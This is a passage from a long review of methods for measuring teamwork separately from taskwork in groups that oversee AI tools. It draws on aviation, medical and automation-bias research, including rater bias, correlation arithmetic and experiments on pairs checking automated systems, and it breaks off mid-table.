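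Perfect agreement between raters would not show that a score measures what it should. If every rater gave every crew a 3, the agreement index r_wg would be 1, but the ratings would not distinguish one crew from another. When the project began, NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory and a project member, found hardly any data on how ratings of non-technical skills related to pilots' actual performance.

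### The rule on technical consequences

Examiners who use NOTECHS may not fail a pilot for poor cooperation alone. Flin and colleagues set out five principles for them. Examiners may assess only observable behaviour, must rate it as acceptable or unacceptable, must see unacceptable behaviour more than once, and must explain any unacceptable rating. Under the fifth principle, the "need for technical consequence", "flight safety must be actually (or potentially) compromised" before an examiner rates a pilot's non-technical skills as unacceptable. This "requires a related objective technical consequence".

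The two sentences are hard to reconcile, since the first allows for potential danger while the second demands something objective. One way to reconcile them is to require that the technical event actually happen, even if the harm is only potential. If a captain ignores the first officer's warning and flies through the assigned altitude, the deviation is an objective technical consequence even if no other aircraft was nearby. Ignoring a warning that turns out to be mistaken has no such consequence, although the habit is just as dangerous.

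British rules have varied on whether poor CRM alone can fail a pilot. In slides from 2002, the CAA told examiners not to record a failed check for poor CRM unless it was associated with a technical failure, and not to record a satisfactory check unless CRM met the company's requirements. A pilot who flew well but cooperated badly could therefore be recorded as neither failed nor satisfactory. For line checks, which are observations of pilots on normal flights, the CAA's current *AMC1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking* allows CRM to be a reason for failure only if the behaviour "could lead to an unacceptable reduction in safety margin". An examiner can therefore fail a pilot after an uneventful flight, but still has to connect the behaviour to safety.

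NOTECHS, a working system subject to a regulator, does not keep teamwork and technical scores independent. A pilot whose behaviour poses no danger cannot fail for poor teamwork. In a collection of NOTECHS verdicts, poor teamwork will tend to accompany technical trouble partly because of this rule, so such data can't show that poor teamwork causes the trouble.

The rule is reasonable because a pilot who fails a check can lose the right to fly, and Flin and colleagues acknowledge that judging behaviour is more subjective than judging technical facts. They intended NOTECHS mainly for debriefing and for finding the causes of a technical failure. OGHFA's *Assessment and Feedback of Non-Technical Skills*, a briefing note for airlines, goes further. It compares technical and non-technical skills to two sides of a coin and calls it "artificial" to assess them separately. According to the CAA, examiners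 in newer training programmes assess both in the same event. They can still record a separate score for each.

An organisation that oversees AI could use the rule for decisions about people but not for diagnosing problems. Raters would score the group's teamwork before they learned which errors it had caught. A second person would ask whether the behaviour had endangered anyone, or could have, only if someone's job or authority was at stake. If raters applied the rule from the start, they might never record a lucky group's poor cooperation.

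### Staged events

Ratings of a whole session depend on what happens to come up. A crew that never disagrees gives a rater no chance to see how it settles disagreements. In event-based assessment, the evaluator plans such moments in advance. Fowlkes and colleagues (1994) developed an early version for US military cargo helicopter crews, called TARGETs (Targeted Acceptable Responses to Generated Events or Tasks). It works as follows:

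1. The evaluator chooses the skills to test. TARGETs covers seven, including assertiveness, leadership and communication.
2. For each skill, the evaluator writes events into a simulated mission that call for it.
3. Before the session, experts list the acceptable responses to each event.
4. During the session or from a recording, raters mark each response as present or absent.

The score for a skill can then be the share of expected responses that occurred. O'Connor and colleagues report that a study of six military aircrew found the measure sensitive, with acceptable inter-rater reliability. The study was very small, but the format has an advantage because a yes-or-no question about a particular moment leaves less room for the rater's general impression than a rating of "cooperation" does.

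Simple agreement between raters can look better than it is when most responses are present. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark 90% of responses as present, and they agree on 85% of them. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9² + 0.1²), so kappa is only 0.17. The raters agree mostly because the events are easy, and an evaluator can learn little from their scores about the few responses that were missing. The evaluator should include some events that many groups get wrong.

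Roberts and colleagues note that writing the scenarios and checklists for staged events takes a lot of work, that each checklist fits only one scenario, and that raters who concentrate on particular events may miss other behaviour. Whitmore (2005), in *Assessing Performance in Complex Team Environments*, adds that the evaluator needs a clear understanding of each operator's task, both alone and as part of the team. A group will also recognise a scenario it has seen before.

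Some instruments combine events with ratings. *An Assessment Methodology for Team Coordination in Combat Mission Training* (Silverman, Spiker and colleagues, 1997) describes a tool for US Air Force special operations crews. Experts watch for key behaviours tied to a scenario and also fill in anchored rating scales. Combining the two makes sense when writing events for every skill would be too much work.

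### An example for a group that reviews AI output

Suppose two radiologists and a clinical safety officer oversee the head CT tool from the Dagstuhl example. In a simulated session, each radiologist reads 20 scans. The evaluator might write the following two triggers, which are illustrative and have not been validated as a test.

| | Trigger 1: a missed bleed | Trigger 2: a phone call |
| --- | --- | --- |
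| What happens | The tool reports no bleeding in a scan that is blurred because the patient moved. There is a small bleed. A similar scan comes up on the other radiologist's list ten minutes later. | An actor playing the vendor phones one radiologist to say that last night's update has made the tool less reliable on scans from the older of the two scanners. |
| Expected taskwork response | The radiologist marks the bleed and corrects the report before signing it. | The radiologist rechecks the reports already signed for that scanner. |
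| Expected teamwork response | The radiologist tells the other one what the tool missed, and in what kind of scan, before the similar scan comes up. | The radiologist tells both colleagues about the update within five minutes, without anyone asking. |

The teamwork responses resemble a marker used in *High-performing trauma teams*, in which observers recorded whether the leader of a hospital trauma team provided information before anyone asked for it.

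A radiologist who misses the bleed in Trigger 1 can't warn anyone about it, so the rater should mark the teamwork response as "no opportunity" rather than absent. Suppose a session has ten such triggers, and the radiologists notice six of the bleeds and pass on five. Their teamwork score is 5 out of 6, or 83%. If the rater counted the four missed bleeds as failures to communicate, the score would be 5 out of 10, or 50%, and the group would lose marks twice for the same misses. Trigger 2 avoids this problem because the phone call guarantees that the radiologist has something to pass on.

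Teamwork can also affect the taskwork score. If the first radiologist gives the warning, the second will find the similar scan easier. The second radiologist's correction is then partly the result of good teamwork, so the evaluator should leave it out of the taskwork score and test that radiologist's taskwork with an unrelated fault.

The taskwork and teamwork scores can come from different sources. The reporting software records whether and when a radiologist corrected the report, while a person listening to an audio recording can judge the warning. If that person doesn't know whether the radiologists caught the bleeds on time, a good result can't influence the teamwork score. The checklist should allow for several acceptable responses, since a message in a shared channel may work as well as speaking across the room.

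### Testing what members know

People can also coordinate without saying much if they know what their colleagues are doing and need. Researchers call this shared knowledge a shared mental model. According to Paris and colleagues, it lets members recognise each other's responsibilities and offer information at the right time. Observers may see little of it, because members who understand each other need to talk less. *Principles for Measuring Teamwork* describes the cognitive side of teamwork as the hardest to measure.

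Nancy Cooke and colleagues developed separate tests of task knowledge and team knowledge, using teams that flew a simulated uncrewed aircraft. To test task knowledge, they had members rate how closely pairs of task concepts were related, and compared the pattern of ratings with that of experts. To test team knowledge, they asked members which information had to pass from one position to another. They could also score members' knowledge of their own part of the job separately from their knowledge of their colleagues' parts.

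For the radiology group, a task question might be "In which patients does the tool miss the most bleeds?" A team question might be "Who can suspend the tool at three in the morning?" The evaluator should score accuracy as well as agreement, because all three members might believe that the vendor reports new faults to the safety officer when nobody does. That mistake could leave a fault unreported for months, and a rater watching a single session would probably not notice it.

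Knowledge tests are easy to repeat. They also separate taskwork from teamwork more cleanly than ratings do, because the evaluator decides in advance which questions concern the task and which concern the team. But they don't show whether people will act on what they know, since someone who knows who can suspend the tool may still hesitate to wake that person up.

### Asking the members

Questionnaires are the most common way to measure teamwork, at least in healthcare. Roberts and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Marlow and colleagues in which 48 of 70 teamwork measures were self-reports. Edmondson's 1999 Psychological Safety scale, one of the most widely used, measures whether members feel safe taking risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake. A questionnaire may be the only practical way to detect distrust that two overseers hide from an observer.

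Members tend to rate themselves more favourably than an observer would. They also usually give their ratings before or after the work, so the ratings don't show how the team changed during it. Averaging the ratings can also hide one member's low score. If four members rate their trust in the group as 5, 5, 5 and 1, the average is 4, the same as if all four had answered 4, but the member who answered 1 may have stopped raising objections. The evaluator should therefore report the lowest rating or the spread along with the average.

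In a 2015 review of 39 teamwork surveys, Valentine, Nembhard and Edmondson found that only 10 met their minimum standards for content validity, structural validity, internal consistency and inter-rater reliability. Knowing how the team performed can also bias members' answers. Members who have just learned that they caught every seeded fault may remember their cooperation as excellent, so they should complete the questionnaire before they see their results.

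### Analysing communication automatically

Trained observers cost money and get tired. The Nexus IPE's *Performance assessment communication and teamwork tools set*, which is for healthcare teams, cut its observation form to 18 ratings because raters found it too long. It also stopped asking raters to note when each behaviour occurred on video, because this took too much effort.

Software can do some of this work. Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams*, reviewed 110 articles and found more than 150 team-related measures. They divide communication measures into content, timing and the pattern of who talks to whom. Timing and pattern are fairly easy to extract from message logs. An evaluator could see within minutes that the radiologists never contact the safety officer. But counting messages doesn't show whether a message was a useful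 warning or a reminder of something everyone knows.

Analysing content was much harder. In 2023, Hidalgo and colleagues described communication measures as complex, demanding in time or resources, and infeasible for many AI agents to process. Large language models have since removed much of the technical difficulty because they can process a long transcript and fill in a rating form for each exchange. This makes it affordable to score every meeting of a review committee, whereas a human rater might attend one in ten.

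To check the model's scores, an evaluator can have trained people and the model score the same transcripts independently, then calculate kappa between them for each dimension. Consistent scores across repeated runs of the model would not show that it agrees with the human raters. The evaluator should also remove any mention of the result from the transcripts, since a language model may be open to the halo effect too. As a further check, the evaluator could give the model two copies of a transcript that differ only in whether the group caught the fault, and see whether the teamwork score changes.

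A more basic limitation of transcripts is that they don't capture work done silently. If a radiologist corrects a report without mentioning it, a model that reads only the transcript can't score taskwork fairly. It may rate people who describe their checking above people who check without comment. Logs from the reporting software are a better source for measuring taskwork, while transcripts are better suited to measuring teamwork.

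### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | What it separates well | Cost | Known weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navy teamwork dimensions | What members pass on from how clearly they say it | Trained observers for every session | Needs a separate measure of taskwork |
| NOTECHS | Social skills from cognitive skills, for each pilot | At least two days of training for each rater | The cognitive ratings rely on talk, and an unacceptable rating needs a link to safety |
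| Staged events (TARGETs) | The taskwork and teamwork responses to the same event | High: experts must write each scenario and checklist | Fits one scenario, and raters may miss unplanned behaviour |
| Knowledge tests | Knowledge of the task from knowledge of the team | Low once the questions and answers exist | People may not act on what they know |
| Self-report scales | Trust and other attitudes from visible behaviour | Low | Flattering answers, and averages that hide one unhappy member |
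| Automated analysis | Patterns of contact (from messages) from actions on the system (from logs) | Low per session after setup and validation | Misses silent work, and content scores need checking against human raters |

Roberts and colleagues recommend combining several methods. An oversight group with a small budget could reasonably start with a short knowledge test for everyone and a few staged events, using system logs to measure the taskwork responses and a trained listener to assess the teamwork ones. Having the same observer fill in a second rating form would be cheaper, but if the two scores were correlated, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the correlation came from the group or the observer.

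## Do the two scores measure different things? Correlations and meta-analyses

An evaluator who scores a group's taskwork and teamwork separately may be measuring the same thing twice. Good groups could be good at everything, or raters could have given high marks on both forms to the groups that impressed them. To rule this out, the evaluator would want to find only a moderate correlation between the two scores, and some cause, such as a training course, that changes one score but not the other. Each score should also improve predictions of the outcome based on the other score alone, which psychologists call incremental validity.

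### What a second score adds to a prediction

A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. If groups' taskwork scores correlate at 0.5 with the share of AI errors they catch, taskwork explains 25% of the variation in catch rates. Taskwork and teamwork scores together explain

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

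where r₁ is the correlation between taskwork and the outcome, r₂ is the correlation between teamwork and the outcome, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two scores. Subtracting r₁² gives the amount that teamwork adds:

Gain = (r₂ − r₁r₁₂)² / (1 − r₁₂²)

The product r₁r₁₂ is the correlation teamwork would have with the outcome if its overlap with taskwork were the only link between them. The gain depends on how far r₂ is from this product. The results below assume that taskwork correlates with the outcome at 0.5 (r₁) and teamwork at 0.3 (r₂).

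| Correlation between the two scores | Variance explained by both | Gain from adding teamwork |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 31.3% | 6.3 points |
| 0.3 | 27.5% | 2.5 points |
| 0.5 | 25.3% | 0.3 points |
| 0.6 | 25.0% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 27.8% | 2.8 points |

The teamwork score is useful when it overlaps little with the taskwork score, but adds almost nothing when the two correlate at 0.5. The gain in the last row comes from giving teamwork a negative weight, so that if two groups have equal taskwork scores, the one with the higher teamwork score gets the lower forecast. This can happen when the teamwork score reflects something irrelevant that also inflates the taskwork score, such as a rater's generosity, so the negative weight isn't evidence that cooperation does harm.

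A teamwork score that correlates with the taskwork score at 0.5 can still be useful. It would add 3 points if it correlated with the outcome at 0.4 instead of 0.3. The evaluator needs to estimate all three correlations, which takes many groups. An evaluator would need nearly 90 groups for an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point gain at the usual 5% significance level, and about 1,800 for the same chance of detecting the gain of 0.3 points.

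Measurement error makes teamwork and taskwork look more distinct than they are. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that does not come from measurement error. If both scores have a reliability of 0.7 and correlate at 0.5, the qualities they measure correlate at about 0.71 (0.5 ÷ 0.7).

Measurement error can also make a second score improve prediction when both scores measure the same thing. Suppose groups differ in a single skill, which correlates with the outcome at 0.6, and both scores are noisy measures of that skill with a reliability of 0.7. Each score then correlates with the outcome at about 0.5, and they correlate with each other at 0.7. Adding the second score still raises the explained variance by more than 4 percentage points, because combining two noisy measures reduces the error. A second taskwork rating would help just as much. So a modest gain shows that the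 second form is worth filling in, but not that it measures teamwork.

### Evidence that they come apart

The most direct test of the distinction concerns planning. In *Distinguishing Between Taskwork and Teamwork Planning in Teams*, Fisher (2014) wrote questionnaire items about how teams plan and used factor analysis, which finds sets of items whose answers rise and fall together. The results supported two factors, one for planning the task and one for planning how to work together. Fisher then confirmed both factors in a separate sample, using slightly modified items. In a third study, each form of planning was independently related to later team processes, and both were linked to performance through those processes.

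In the radiology department, task planning might mean deciding which scans need a second reading, and team planning might mean deciding who tells the safety officer about a bad one. Fisher's results suggest that a group can be noticeably better at one kind of planning than the other. But planning is only a small part of the work, and some definitions count all planning as teamwork. McEwan and colleagues, for example, include setting goals and drawing up action plans among teamwork behaviours, whatever the plans are about. By that definition, Fisher distinguished two kinds of teamwork and did not separate teamwork from taskwork.

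Stevens and Galloway (2022), in *Exploring how healthcare teams balance the neurodynamics of autonomous and collaborative behaviors*, looked for the distinction in brain activity. They recorded electrical signals from the scalps of people in small healthcare teams during simulations. One measure estimated each person's uncertainty about the task, and another tracked how far two members' brain signals moved together, which they treat as a required component of social interaction. The measures showed no interdependence, and sustained periods of one did not coincide with sustained periods of the other. The study was a proof of concept with very few teams, and neither measure scores how well anyone worked. But it raises the possibility that people alternate between taskwork and teamwork over stretches of 15 to 30 seconds. If so, the two could compete for time within a session even if groups that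 are good at one tend to be good at the other.

Training studies provide stronger evidence because they can show cause and effect. In a meta-analysis, McEwan and colleagues statistically combined the results of controlled trials that compared teams with and without teamwork training. They excluded training that also taught taskwork, so a rise in performance should not come from better technical skills. The 51 articles they included covered 72 interventions and 8,439 participants. The table gives effects in standard deviations (d).

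| What the studies measured | Interventions | Average effect (95% interval) | Average without outliers | Range without outliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teamwork | 39 | 0.68 (0.43 to 0.94) | 0.55 | −0.24 to 1.98 |
| Team performance | 50 | 0.92 (0.65 to 1.19) | 0.58 | −0.17 to 1.89 |

An effect of 0.58 means that the average trained team does better than about 72% of untrained ones. The gain in performance was about the same on objective measures (0.61) as on ratings by third parties (0.56), so generous raters can't explain it. But the results vary a great deal. McEwan and colleagues estimate that, even with the outliers removed, real differences between studies rather than chance account for 57% of the variation in the performance effects and 81% in the teamwork effects.

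These trials show that teaching people to work together can improve results, but it is less clear whether a teamwork score captures what improved. Training aimed at a single dimension of teamwork had almost no effect on measured teamwork (0.05, from six interventions) but a clear effect on performance (0.61, from twenty). Lectures showed a similar pattern (0.19 for teamwork, which was not significant, and 0.41 for performance). The two averages come from partly different studies, so they can't be compared directly. The teamwork measures may have missed the change, or the training may have worked in some other way, for instance by giving people clearer goals.

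Excluding outliers, thirteen of the interventions have effect sizes for both teamwork and performance. If teamwork scores measured what made the training work, the courses that raised them most should also have raised performance most. The unweighted correlation between the two effects, calculated from the published figures, is only 0.11, though with so few interventions the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The two effects differed widely in some studies. Brannick's 2005 aviation training raised teamwork by 1.23 standard deviations and performance by 0.24. In Dibble's 2010 study, teamwork fell by 0.24 while performance rose by 0.18.

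### One course, two scores

None of those averages includes a separate taskwork score, but a randomised trial in two Swedish intensive care units does. In *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?* (Jonsson, Brulin and colleagues, 2021), 20 teams of nurses and doctors treated a patient simulator, first for obstructive lung disease and then for septic shock. Eleven teams also received two hours of education in situation awareness, which means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The other nine had the same simulations and a debriefing that didn't focus on situation awareness.

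Two of the researchers scored the videos without knowing which teams had taken the course. They scored team performance with an instrument called TEAM, which rates items on leadership, teamwork and task management from 0 to 4. They measured task performance with a checklist, scored from 0 to 3, of how the team managed the patient's airway, breathing, circulation and so on. The table shows how much more the teams that took the course improved from one case to the next than the control teams.

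| Score | Extra improvement | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TEAM, leadership | 0.42 | 0.003 |
| TEAM, task management | 0.36 | 0.018 |
| TEAM, teamwork | 0.06 | 0.508 |
| TEAM, total | 0.18 | 0.030 |
| Clinical checklist | −0.08 | 0.492 |

The total team score rose and the task score did not, as an evaluator would hope. The same two people scored both, so they were not just giving educated teams higher marks for everything. The checklist result is fairly informative for such a small trial. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.15. By comparison, both groups improved by 0.3 to 0.4 between the cases, apparently through practice or because the second case suited them better.

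There are several reasons for caution. The subscale named "teamwork", which has seven of the eleven items, hardly changed. Leadership and task management did, but task management could count as either teamwork or taskwork. The teams had also treated a patient some months earlier, before the course, and with that session as the baseline, the educated teams had no significant advantage on any score. Jonsson and colleagues made 13 comparisons, and only the leadership result would survive a strict correction for that number. They also did not test whether the effect on the team score was larger than the effect on the checklist, and finding one effect significant and the other not does not establish that they differ.

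The course did not detectably improve situation awareness itself, as measured by pausing the simulation and questioning the participants (p = 0.062). So the trial gives some evidence that a team score can change independently, but it is unclear what caused the change.

### Evidence that they go together

If raters can tell different aspects of group work apart, their scores for different parts of teamwork should differ too. Marks, Mathieu and Zaccaro (2001) divided teamwork processes into three dimensions. Roberts and colleagues describe these as transition processes such as setting goals, action processes such as coordination, and interpersonal processes such as managing conflict. LePine, Piccolo and colleagues tested this model in *A Meta-Analysis Of Teamwork Processes* (2008), using correlations from earlier research. The narrower processes grouped into the three dimensions, but the dimensions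 also formed one general teamwork factor. All three were positively related to team performance, to a similar degree.

A rating form with ten lines for teamwork may therefore produce roughly the same score on every line. This is not an argument against scoring taskwork separately, which LePine and colleagues did not set out to test. But a general factor could arise either because groups that coordinate well also handle conflict well, or because raters form one opinion of a group and express it on every line. If the cause is the raters' overall opinion, it will probably affect the taskwork scores too.

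Medical studies have compared the two kinds of score directly, usually under the names "technical" and "non-technical" skills. Gamborg, Salling and colleagues (2024), in *Training technical or non-technical skills*, found 203 studies that assessed both. Only 46 tested whether the scores were correlated, and 40 of those found a positive correlation. Gamborg and colleagues suggest that the distinction may be arbitrary in designing training.

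That conclusion goes further than the count allows, because correlations of 0.2 and 0.9 are both positive but have very different consequences in the formula above. Gamborg and colleagues also classed every skill other than bodily movement as non-technical. Their non-technical category therefore includes some taskwork, as it does in NOTECHS, so some of the overlap they found is between different parts of taskwork.

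Individual studies give more useful figures. *Teamwork Assessment Tools in Modern Surgical Practice* describes an observational study of 85 surgical trainees over 404 procedures. The trainees' ratings for non-technical skills, including communication and teamwork, had correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 with a standard measure of technical skill. *The Creation of Shared Mental Models in Simulation Training* reports a correlation of about 0.60 between non-technical and technical scores in simulated resuscitations.

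If teamwork and taskwork scores correlated within the range found for surgical trainees, adding the teamwork score would explain between practically nothing and 1.2 percentage points more of the variance in outcomes. This calculation uses the earlier outcome correlations of 0.5 for taskwork and 0.3 for teamwork, which are only illustrative, and most of the surgical ratings concern individuals. Still, the correlations between the two scores are high enough that nobody should assume a teamwork score will explain additional variance.

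Differences in case difficulty may also contribute to the correlations. An easy case leaves people time to talk and gives them fewer chances to make mistakes, so both scores rise. A group that reviews a week of clear AI errors would look more skilled and more cooperative than one that reviews a week of subtle errors. Giving every group the same seeded faults removes this source of correlation, but observers of real emergencies can't do that.

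### When the result colours the rating

Raters are another possible cause. In 1975, the psychologist Barry Staw had 60 undergraduates work in groups on a financial puzzle for half an hour. Regardless of how the groups had actually performed, he told some that they had "done quite well" and others that they had "not done too well". Members' ratings of themselves and their groups matched this feedback. Another 60 students, who only heard and read a description of a group doing the task, showed the same pattern. Staw concluded that when ratings of a group correlate with its results, the raters may just be reporting their theories of what good groups are like.

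Researchers call this the performance-cue bias, a halo effect that comes from being told the result. Moody (2005), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Performance-Cue Bias*, combined 43 effect sizes from experiments with 4,013 participants. On average, raters who heard that a person or group had done well gave ratings 0.65 standard deviations higher than raters who heard that they had done badly. The bias was larger for ratings of groups (0.86) than for ratings of leaders (0.52).

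An effect of 0.86 equals a correlation of about 0.40 between the result and the rating, if half the raters hear that the result was good and half hear that it was bad. So a sizeable correlation between teamwork ratings and outcomes can appear even when teamwork and outcomes are unrelated. The laboratory figure may overstate the problem for working evaluators, because all the participants were undergraduates, they mostly rated strangers, and they heard that the result was clearly good or bad, whereas many real results are middling.

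In some experiments, raters marked which behaviours on a list they had seen. In Moody's figures, the bias was about as large in their false alarms (0.50), where they reported something that had not happened, as in their hits (0.48). This suggests that the news changes how readily raters report a behaviour (their criterion, in signal detection theory) rather than how well they can tell whether it happened (their sensitivity).

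Members' own ratings can have the same problem. Gladstein tested a broad model of group effectiveness on 100 sales teams in the communications industry. Traditional theories of group effectiveness explained 90% of the variance in the teams' satisfaction and self-reported effectiveness, but none of the variance in their sales. Those theories also matched the members' own implicit theories. An evaluator who gave an oversight group one questionnaire about its cooperation and another about its effectiveness could find a strong correlation between the two that is unrelated to how many AI errors the group catches.

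### How well the remedies work

Raters can guess a group's result even when it is withheld from them as a precaution. Martell, Guzzo and Willis (1995), in *A Methodological and Substantive Note on the Performance-Cue Effect*, had people watch a work group without telling them how it had done. The observers formed their own impressions, and the performance-cue effect persisted. Martell and colleagues concluded that participants in earlier experiments had not merely gone along with what the experimenter believed. They attribute the effect to a systematic bias in how people respond.

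Blinding may work better for oversight groups than for the work group in that experiment. A rater who doesn't know which of an AI tool's reports contain seeded faults can't easily tell from the radiologists' discussion whether they judged the reports correctly. But the rater could still guess that a fluent, confident group succeeded, and might then credit it with sharing information that nobody shared.

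A related precaution is to collect raters' scores before anyone knows the outcome. Moody's comparison of timings supports this indirectly. The bias was substantial (0.77) even when raters heard the result only after they had finished watching, so collecting their scores first should have prevented it. Moody compared people who heard the result before, during or after watching, but did not directly test whether submitting ratings before hearing it made a difference. The precaution is easy to take, but it does not address impressions that raters form for themselves.

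Using different people to score taskwork and teamwork prevents one person's opinion from shaping both scores. Brogaard, Hvidman and colleagues (2022), in *Teamwork and Adherence to Guideline on Newborn Resuscitation*, used separate raters for videos from two Danish hospitals of 43 real births in which the newborn had not responded well to stimulation. Two physicians rated the teams' non-technical skills from 1 to 5, and two experts in neonatology separately scored how well the teams had followed the resuscitation guideline. The raters in each pair agreed closely.

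The two scores were still strongly related. Teams with an excellent non-technical score had an 87% chance of a high clinical score, compared with 16% for teams with an average one. A single rater's halo effect can't explain this, because different pairs of raters gave the two scores, so it is good evidence that the association is partly real. But all four raters watched the same nine-minute clips, and Brogaard and colleagues acknowledge that they could not blind the clinical raters to the teamwork or the teamwork raters to the clinical performance. A calm room, for example, could have led both pairs to give higher scores.

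Calm was the best predictor of the clinical score. Teams that scored 5 for the environment of the room, which covers orderliness and the absence of visible stress, had clinical scores 21 points higher (out of 100) than teams that scored 3. The difference was 11 points for leadership and teamwork and 9 points for communication between team members, though the uncertainty range for communication included zero. Staying calm may help a team treat a newborn well, but a team may also stay calm because the newborn is recovering. The non-technical score could therefore partly be a result of clinical success, even when separate raters give the two scores.

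Brogaard and colleagues also had no comparison group of videos in which the same people scored both dimensions, so their study can't show how much of the usual correlation is eliminated by using separate raters. An evaluator could find out with fairly little effort by randomly assigning each recording either to one rater who scores both dimensions or to two who score one each. Scoring taskwork from system logs and teamwork from audio, as in the radiology example, would separate the two scores more strictly.

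The wording of the form also affects the bias. Moody found a bias of 0.98 for evaluative scales, which ask how good something was, and 0.52 for ratings of specific behaviour. Asking whether anyone told the safety officer about the missed bleed is therefore less prone to bias than asking how well the group communicated, although about half of the bias remains.

Researchers have also tried to remove the bias by training raters. Across six effects from experiments with some form of training, the average bias was 0.30 and no longer significant, against 0.70 without training. Moody's descriptions of the methods show that some worked better than others. Raters who were told about the halo effect and urged to consider strengths and weaknesses separately gave less accurate ratings than people with no training. Asking raters to recall whatever they could before rating made no difference, but having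 them list what they had seen under each heading of the form did help. Martell and Evans got good results by telling raters to report only behaviour they could recall in vivid detail, and not behaviour that merely felt familiar.

In an experiment by Martell and Leavitt, raters who discussed a videotaped work group and reached a consensus before filling in the form showed no effect of the feedback. However, once raters have agreed on their answers, their scores are no longer independent, so an evaluator can't compare them to check how reliable the ratings are. The evaluator could ask for individual ratings first and a joint one afterwards, but the experiment did not test that order.

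## Experiments on pairs and groups checking automated systems

Experiments don't need raters if a computer records what people check and which errors they catch. They can also show what a second overseer adds, because experimenters can randomly assign people to watch an automated system alone or in pairs. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1990s, mostly with students and fairly simple automated aids.

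### One or two people in a simulated cockpit

In work for NASA, Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied automation bias, which means relying on an automated aid instead of checking. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid missed it, and a commission error when they follow the aid even though it is wrong. Skitka's 1998 report, *Automation*, describes several experiments on these errors. One compared crews with people working alone, and Skitka and colleagues' *Automation bias and errors* (2000) is the journal version of that experiment.

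Participants flew a much simplified aircraft on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge went into the red. An automated aid announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told participants that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

In a preliminary experiment, 80 students worked alone, with or without the aid. Those without it missed an average of 0.18 of six critical events. Those with the aid, which failed to announce these six events, missed an average of 2.44. The events were therefore easy to see, and the aided students missed them because they had come to depend on the announcements. The aided students still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall (88.7 against 83.7), so an overall outcome score would have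 favoured the aid and hidden the weakness it introduced.

The crew experiment had 144 students: 48 worked alone and 96 worked in two-person crews. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. In each crew, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring and also worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work.

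Skitka also varied the training. Some participants learned that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and others learned that they had to. A third of the participants also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

Averaged over all conditions, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either. The "Verify" prompt didn't help, and neither did telling people they must check. Teaching them about the two errors reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 under the normal training, but had no effect on omission errors. One plausible reason is that a wrong directive gives people something to check, whereas nothing draws their attention to an event the aid has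 missed.

### What a second person should have added

Participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors, so they missed 31% of the six unannounced events. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss about 10% of the events, or 0.6 of the six. By the same calculation, commission errors would fall from 3.25 to 1.8 if one person's objection were enough to stop a wrong action.

This comparison is rough because the published averages pool solo operators with crews. If the crews had performed like independent checkers, the overall average of 1.85 would imply about 2.6 omission errors for people working alone and 1.1 for crews. With 48 of each and a standard deviation of 1.81, Skitka would very probably have detected a difference of that size. The results are therefore good evidence against the full theoretical gain, but Skitka could easily have missed a benefit of half an error.

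The calculation also assumes that all six events were equally hard. Suppose people miss three of them 52% of the time and the other three 10% of the time, which gives the same average of 31%. Two independent checkers would both miss 0.8 events on average instead of 0.6. If nearly everyone missed the same two events and nobody missed the rest, a second checker would add almost nothing. Both crew members also depended on the same aid, so they had the same reason to miss the same events.

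The arithmetic problems are another reason for caution. A co-pilot who is multiplying two-digit numbers cannot give full attention to monitoring. The distraction is realistic, since real co-pilots and radiologists also have other work, but it makes it harder to conclude that a second person adds nothing to the monitoring.

Skitka's data can't show why the crews did no better. Only the pilot pressed the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed an unannounced event had to tell the pilot about it. The co-pilot might have been doing arithmetic and never looked at the gauge, which is a failure of taskwork. The co-pilot might also have noticed the event and kept quiet, or spoken up without persuading the pilot, which are failures of teamwork. The computer recorded the same missed button press in every case, and Skitka reported no data on what crew members said to each other or what they looked at.

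In another of Skitka's experiments, 70 students said which of two aircraft engines they would shut down when the computer indicated a problem with one and the gauges indicated a problem with the other. The students knew how reliable each source was and generally followed the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check other sources, rather than because they check them and discount what they see. That points indirectly towards taskwork, but the scenario had no second person in it.

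Skitka mentions a companion simulation at NASA Ames in which professional pilots also showed automation bias when they flew in crews. No pilots flew alone in that simulation, so it can't show how many errors a pilot would have made without a crew. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, cite a 2001 paper on aircrews by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues as further evidence that teams had no obvious advantage.

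### Counting the checks

Cymek and colleagues, at the Technical University of Berlin, pointed out that Skitka had not directly measured individual monitoring. They recorded each person's checking to test for social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group.

The 36 participants, nearly all students, worked in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. An automated system diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another and announced what it was going to do. To verify a diagnosis, participants had to click on two readings, such as temperature and pressure. They had two other tasks at the same time. Some were solely responsible for the monitoring. Others believed they shared it with a partner at the next workstation and that only the pair's combined performance would count. Partners were not allowed to talk and could not see each other's screens. Their workstations were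 not really connected, so the researchers calculated each pair's result afterwards from the two logs.

The automated system never made a mistake, so everyone would have had the same outcome score, and only the logs could show a difference. The last two rows of this table are calculations from the published averages.

| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
| --- | --- |
| One person working alone | 112 |
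| One person with a partner | 85 |
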